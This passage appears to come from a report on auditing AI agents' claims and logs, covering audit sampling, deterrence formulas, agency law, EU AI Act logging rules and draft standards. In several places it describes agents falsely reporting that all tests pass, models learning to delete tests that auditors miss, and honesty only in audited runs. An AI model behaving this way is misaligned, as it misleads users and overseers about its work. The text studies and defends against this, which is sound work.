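A small log needs somewhat fewer checks because the auditor doesn't pick the same action twice. For 1,000 actions with 10 bad ones, about 260 checks are enough.

The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every bad action in the sample. If the auditor recognises only a fraction d of them, f becomes f × d. At the 39% success rate from Dissanayake and colleagues' study, an auditor would need about 760 checks instead of 299. A reviewer who skims 760 entries may well recognise fewer than 39% of the bad actions.

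If the agent's fault rate were 1% or more, checking 299 actions would probably reveal at least one fault. The agent may still have made mistakes even if all 299 checks are clean. If one of 10,000 actions is a disastrous payment, a sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including it. The payments developer should check every refund and sample only the actions where a mistake would do little harm.

### Which reports to check

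Economists have studied a similar problem in lending. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend considered an investor who funds a project but can't see how much it earns without paying for an inspection. The owner knows the earnings and could lie about them.

Suppose the owner owes the investor $50. If the project earns $60 or $80, the owner pays $50 and the investor doesn't inspect. If the owner reports only $30, the investor inspects and takes whatever is there, up to $50. The payment has to be the same for every report that doesn't trigger an inspection, because otherwise the owner would always choose the one with the lowest payment. Falsely reporting low earnings doesn't help, because the inspection would reveal the lie. This arrangement resembles an ordinary loan, in which the lender investigates only when the borrower can't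 pay.

Reports need checking when someone would gain by faking them. Unlike a borrower, who gains by reporting bad news, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks gains by reporting success. The payments developer can therefore usually accept "three tests still fail" without checking it, but should check "all tests pass". The models in Bottman and Oblomkov's code task likewise bluffed by giving the verdict that nobody checked.

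Lenders save money this way because most borrowers repay. Agents usually report success, so a user who followed the same rule would have to check most reports. That is practical if the check is automatic, such as rerunning the tests. When checks take more work, the user can audit reports at random. Townsend also recognised that random audits could cost less than inspecting every report of a certain kind.

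### When missing evidence is bad news

The user can sometimes learn something from the fact that the operator doesn't provide a record. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should assume the worst when a seller could prove a product's quality but chooses not to.

Suppose four operators each have a log that proves how many of 40 tests passed, and the counts are 40, 39, 38 and 37. A user who sees no log might assume the average, 38.5. The operators with 40 and 39 would then show their logs, because their counts are higher than the user's guess. Only 38 and 37 would remain hidden, so the user would lower the guess to 37.5. The operator with 38 would then show its log too, and the user could conclude that the operator still hiding its log had 37.

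This works only if showing the log is no burden, the operator can't falsify it, and the user knows that the operator has it. The third condition fails if, for example, each operator has a 50% chance of losing its log for innocent reasons. If the operators with 38 and 37 then hide their logs, the average among operators who show no log is about 38.2, which is better than either could prove. Both can therefore gain by pretending that their logs were lost.

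A missing record is most informative when the operator had promised to keep it. If the contract requires a log and a signed checkpoint after each run, losing either one is itself a failure to meet the contract. A user can therefore refuse to accept the work even if they agree with Zhao that a claim cannot be decided without the log.

### When random audits deter a false report

Suppose a false report of success gains the reporter g if nobody discovers it, and costs a penalty L if someone does. An honest report gains nothing. An auditor checks a random fraction a of reports and recognises a false one with probability d. The average payoff from a false report is:

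(1 − ad)g − adL

This is below zero, so honesty pays better, when:

a > g / (d(g + L))

For a gain of 1, the auditor has to check more than the following share of reports:

| Penalty | Auditor recognises every false report | Auditor recognises 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No audit rate is enough |
| 4 | 20% | 51% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 19 | 5% | 13% |

An auditor that often misses false reports therefore needs a much heavier penalty or many more audits. The average recognition rate can also hide kinds of false report that the auditor rarely recognises. With a penalty of 9, a kind that the auditor recognises only 8% of the time is still worthwhile for the reporter, even if the auditor checks every report.

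The calculation fits a company, which loses money when a regulator or customer catches it, but a penalty imposed on a trained model after deployment doesn't change the model unless its developer uses the audit results in further training. Telling the agent that someone may audit its reports might make it more careful, but that would be an effect of the instruction, not of the penalty.

If audit results determine rewards during training, the same formula applies even if the model never reasons about audits. When honest reports earn more reward on average, training tends to make them more common. But training can reinforce honest reports only if the model already produces some, as Feng and colleagues found with admissions of failure. The audits also have to be unpredictable, or the model may learn to be honest only in the runs that get checked.

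Training can also teach the model to exploit what auditors miss. If auditors notice skipped tests but not deleted ones, the model may learn to delete tests, and the auditors will recognize a smaller share of false reports as training continues. The developer therefore has to keep measuring that share, for example by planting known false reports among those the auditors check.

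## Who may read the record and how long it is kept

An audit requires a record that the auditor can read. The payments developer's log may be complete, and an outside witness may hold its checkpoint, but neither helps if the operator won't release the log or routinely deletes logs after a month.

| Reader | What they can usually obtain | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer using a hosted agent | The report, the chat history and whatever the product displays | The company holds everything else |
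| Employee | The same, or a full transcript if the agent runs on their own computer | The employer's settings and policies |
| Administrator | Audit records or exported events for the whole company | Content that the export leaves out, and the retention period |
| Operator | Everything the harness logged | Its own deletion rules |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the operator hands over, plus records from any second writer that cooperates | The contract, and promises of secrecy to other people |

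An employee may need the record to defend themselves, because it describes the employee as well as the agent. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot, for example, include a flag for prompts in which the user tried to get around the assistant's safety limits. The employer's administrators can read that flag, but an employee flagged by mistake would have to ask the employer for the record to contest the flag.

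An outside auditor depends on the operator's cooperation unless a contract or law requires it. Zhao advises buyers to ask a vendor who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor the buyer appoints, can obtain it. The best time to ask is before the purchase, because the vendor has more reason to agree while it is still trying to make the sale.

### How long the record lasts

Microsoft keeps audit logs of employees' use of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, if the employer turns these logs on and pays for them. Under its zero data retention option, OpenAI doesn't keep the model's messages. This protects a company's secrets but may leave no copy outside the operator's control. The operator chooses this option, so the product's users may not know about it.

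How long a log is kept should depend on how long mistakes take to surface. A failed test usually causes trouble within days, but a wrong payment can go unnoticed for a year. Suppose an agent sends a wrong refund on 1 March and the company's accountants find the error when they close the books in January. By then, both a 30-day log and a 180-day log would be gone.

### What a human agent would owe

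In law, a person who acts for someone else (the agent) generally has a duty to keep that person (the principal) informed. Section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they matter to the agent's duties. The requirement doesn't apply where passing on a fact would violate a stronger duty to someone else. Section 8.12 requires the agent to keep accounts of the principal's money and property and present them to the principal, unless the two have agreed otherwise.

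*Lord Eldon Redux* (Licht, 2017) treats such duties as a response to the agent knowing more than the principal, a problem that the English judge Lord Eldon described in the early nineteenth century. AI agents create the same problem. A human agent who saw three tests fail and reported only that the service was repaired would probably breach section 8.11. One who paid refunds with the principal's money would have to account for them under section 8.12.

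Neither section binds software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons, one of whom consents to act for the other. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't owe a duty or be sued for an account.

The duties may still bind the people and companies that use the software. Employees are their employer's agents, so the payments developer may have to tell the employer about the failed tests. This duty extends to facts the developer should have known, so the AI agent's report of success may not excuse the developer. A travel company that agrees to book trips for a customer probably has to account for the customer's money even if an AI agent makes the bookings.

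A company that only sells the software has usually not agreed to act for the customer, so the customer's rights come mainly from the contract. A hosted assistant that shops with a customer's card is a harder case, because courts may have to decide whether its operator sells a tool or acts for the customer. Even where the duty applies, the operator might satisfy it with a statement of payments instead of the raw log.

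### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging rules cover only high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in hiring and credit assessment. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The logging rules probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but not to a coding agent that repairs a payments service.

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, except for personal purposes. The deployer is usually the agent's operator.

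| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | A system that can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Giving authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request |
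| 26(6) | Deployer | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the logs to help identify risks and major changes to the system, and to help the provider and deployer monitor it. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must log, among other things, when each use began and ended and who verified the results. The provider of any other high-risk agent might comply without logging the exit status of every command. An auditor could then receive a lawful log that lacks the information needed to check a claim about test results.

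Article 14 doesn't fill this gap, since a log of approvals does not show what the overseer understood.

The six-month minimum in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* applies unless other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise. It covers only logs under a company's control, so a user may first have to find out which company has them. Microsoft's 180-day retention period would fall just short of the minimum, since any six consecutive months contain at least 181 days. A deployer that relied on those logs would have to export them before they expired.

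None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because technical standards were late. Many older systems will be exempt. For example, if a company launches a hiring agent for private employers in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the duties may never apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

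### Whether the user has a right to the log

The provisions on logs give access to authorities but not to the people a system affects. Those people have a narrower right, described in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, to ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III uses, but only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

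Suppose a hiring agent fails to open an applicant's CV and rates the applicant on the cover letter alone. The employer might honestly explain that the agent gave a low rating for experience. The log would show that the agent never read the CV, but Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to see the log. The applicant has to rely on the employer's account, much as a user relies on an agent's report.

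BEUC, a European consumer group, says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it campaigned for this right because people can't challenge a mistaken decision without knowing the reasons for it. According to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical effect because it covers few systems and the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already contains a similar one.

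The GDPR also comes closest to giving people a right to the log. They can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which can include data in logs, whether or not the system is high-risk. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer was entitled to know when and why bank staff had looked at their data, but normally not which employees had. A customer could similarly request the log entries about their own refund.

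This right would not help the payments developer, because the test results are not the developer's personal data. If a high-risk system were involved, the developer could complain to an authority, which could then request the log. But Article 21 does not require the authority to show the log to the person who complained. Most users of coding agents can therefore get access only through a contract.

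### Draft standards

Two draft standards on logging by AI systems, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, will add detail to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Once the EU formally cites a European standard, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to Zhao, in September 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was under approval.

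CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, lists events that should trigger logging, such as software errors, users' requests and their outcomes. It has separate provisions on access for third parties, AI users and AI providers, but it defines an AI user as an organisation or entity that uses AI products. In the hiring example, that would be the employer, not the applicant.

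CEN's *prEN 18229-1* links log retention to the possible harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the logs have to last until someone can identify it and trace its cause. The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event, so a refund that never arrives could belong in the log. It describes traceability under Article 12 in terms of what an authority or provider can verify, without mentioning users.

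The draft also defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. A hash chain alone doesn't provide integrity in that sense, so a buyer whose vendor promises "log integrity" should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

The IETF draft on agent authorization, now called AI Identity Management System (AIMS), requires tamper-evident audit records. The working group's version dates from September 2026, is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty. Zhao notes that the draft lets each deployment choose its policies and compliance criteria. Zhao wants such guidance to also ask every deployment to name a second writer for each class of important action and routinely compare the two records.

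Zhao also discusses two 2026 drafts from NIST, the US standards institute, which have less to do with logs. NIST AI 300-1 provides templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so it has no set place for describing an agent's approval step. NIST AI 200-2 is about evaluating AI systems. Both are guidance, so neither could give users a legal right to a log.

### The case against keeping everything

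A complete log contains everything the agent read, including any passwords and customers' details, and anyone who steals the log gets all of it. The customers probably don't expect the developer, the operator and an auditor to read their data, and the log may later be disclosed in a lawsuit. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 adds that logging is costly and can slow a system down.

The GDPR generally forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so keeping every log forever would often be illegal. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the AI Act's six-month minimum as a legal baseline for deciding how long to keep logs. But according to the ISO draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is a reason to keep more at first and cut back later.

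An operator can reduce the risk by storing only a hash of a sensitive entry, but someone may be able to work out the entry from its hash. For example, if an entry contains only the number of tests passed out of 40, anyone with the hash can hash all 41 possible totals and see which one matches. To prevent this, the harness can add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and store that number with the contents.

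If a customer asks the operator to delete their data, the operator can delete the entry's contents and the random number but keep the hash. The chain still verifies, but nobody can recover the entry from the hash. The hash is then useful as evidence only if someone else, such as the user, kept the original entry and the random number.

Selective disclosure lets an operator decrypt only the entries that matter to a dispute. But an operator that chooses the entries could leave out a failed test run, so the auditor should see the time and type of every entry and choose which ones the operator decrypts.

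Short retention limits what a thief can steal, but it also destroys evidence of mistakes that are discovered late. An operator could delete full tool outputs after a month and keep the amounts, recipients and approvals for as long as someone might dispute a payment. It should also suspend deletion as soon as a user raises a dispute, because otherwise it could wait until the evidence is deleted.

A trusted third party can read the log on the user's behalf. An auditor who has promised secrecy could examine the whole run and tell the developer only that three tests failed. This protects other people's data, but the developer has to trust the auditor, so the operator shouldn't be the only one who chooses and pays the auditor. Hiring one is too expensive for a dispute over a $20 refund. In the payments case, the operator could spend less by sending the developer a copy of the log after each run,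 with passwords and customer data removed and each removal marked.
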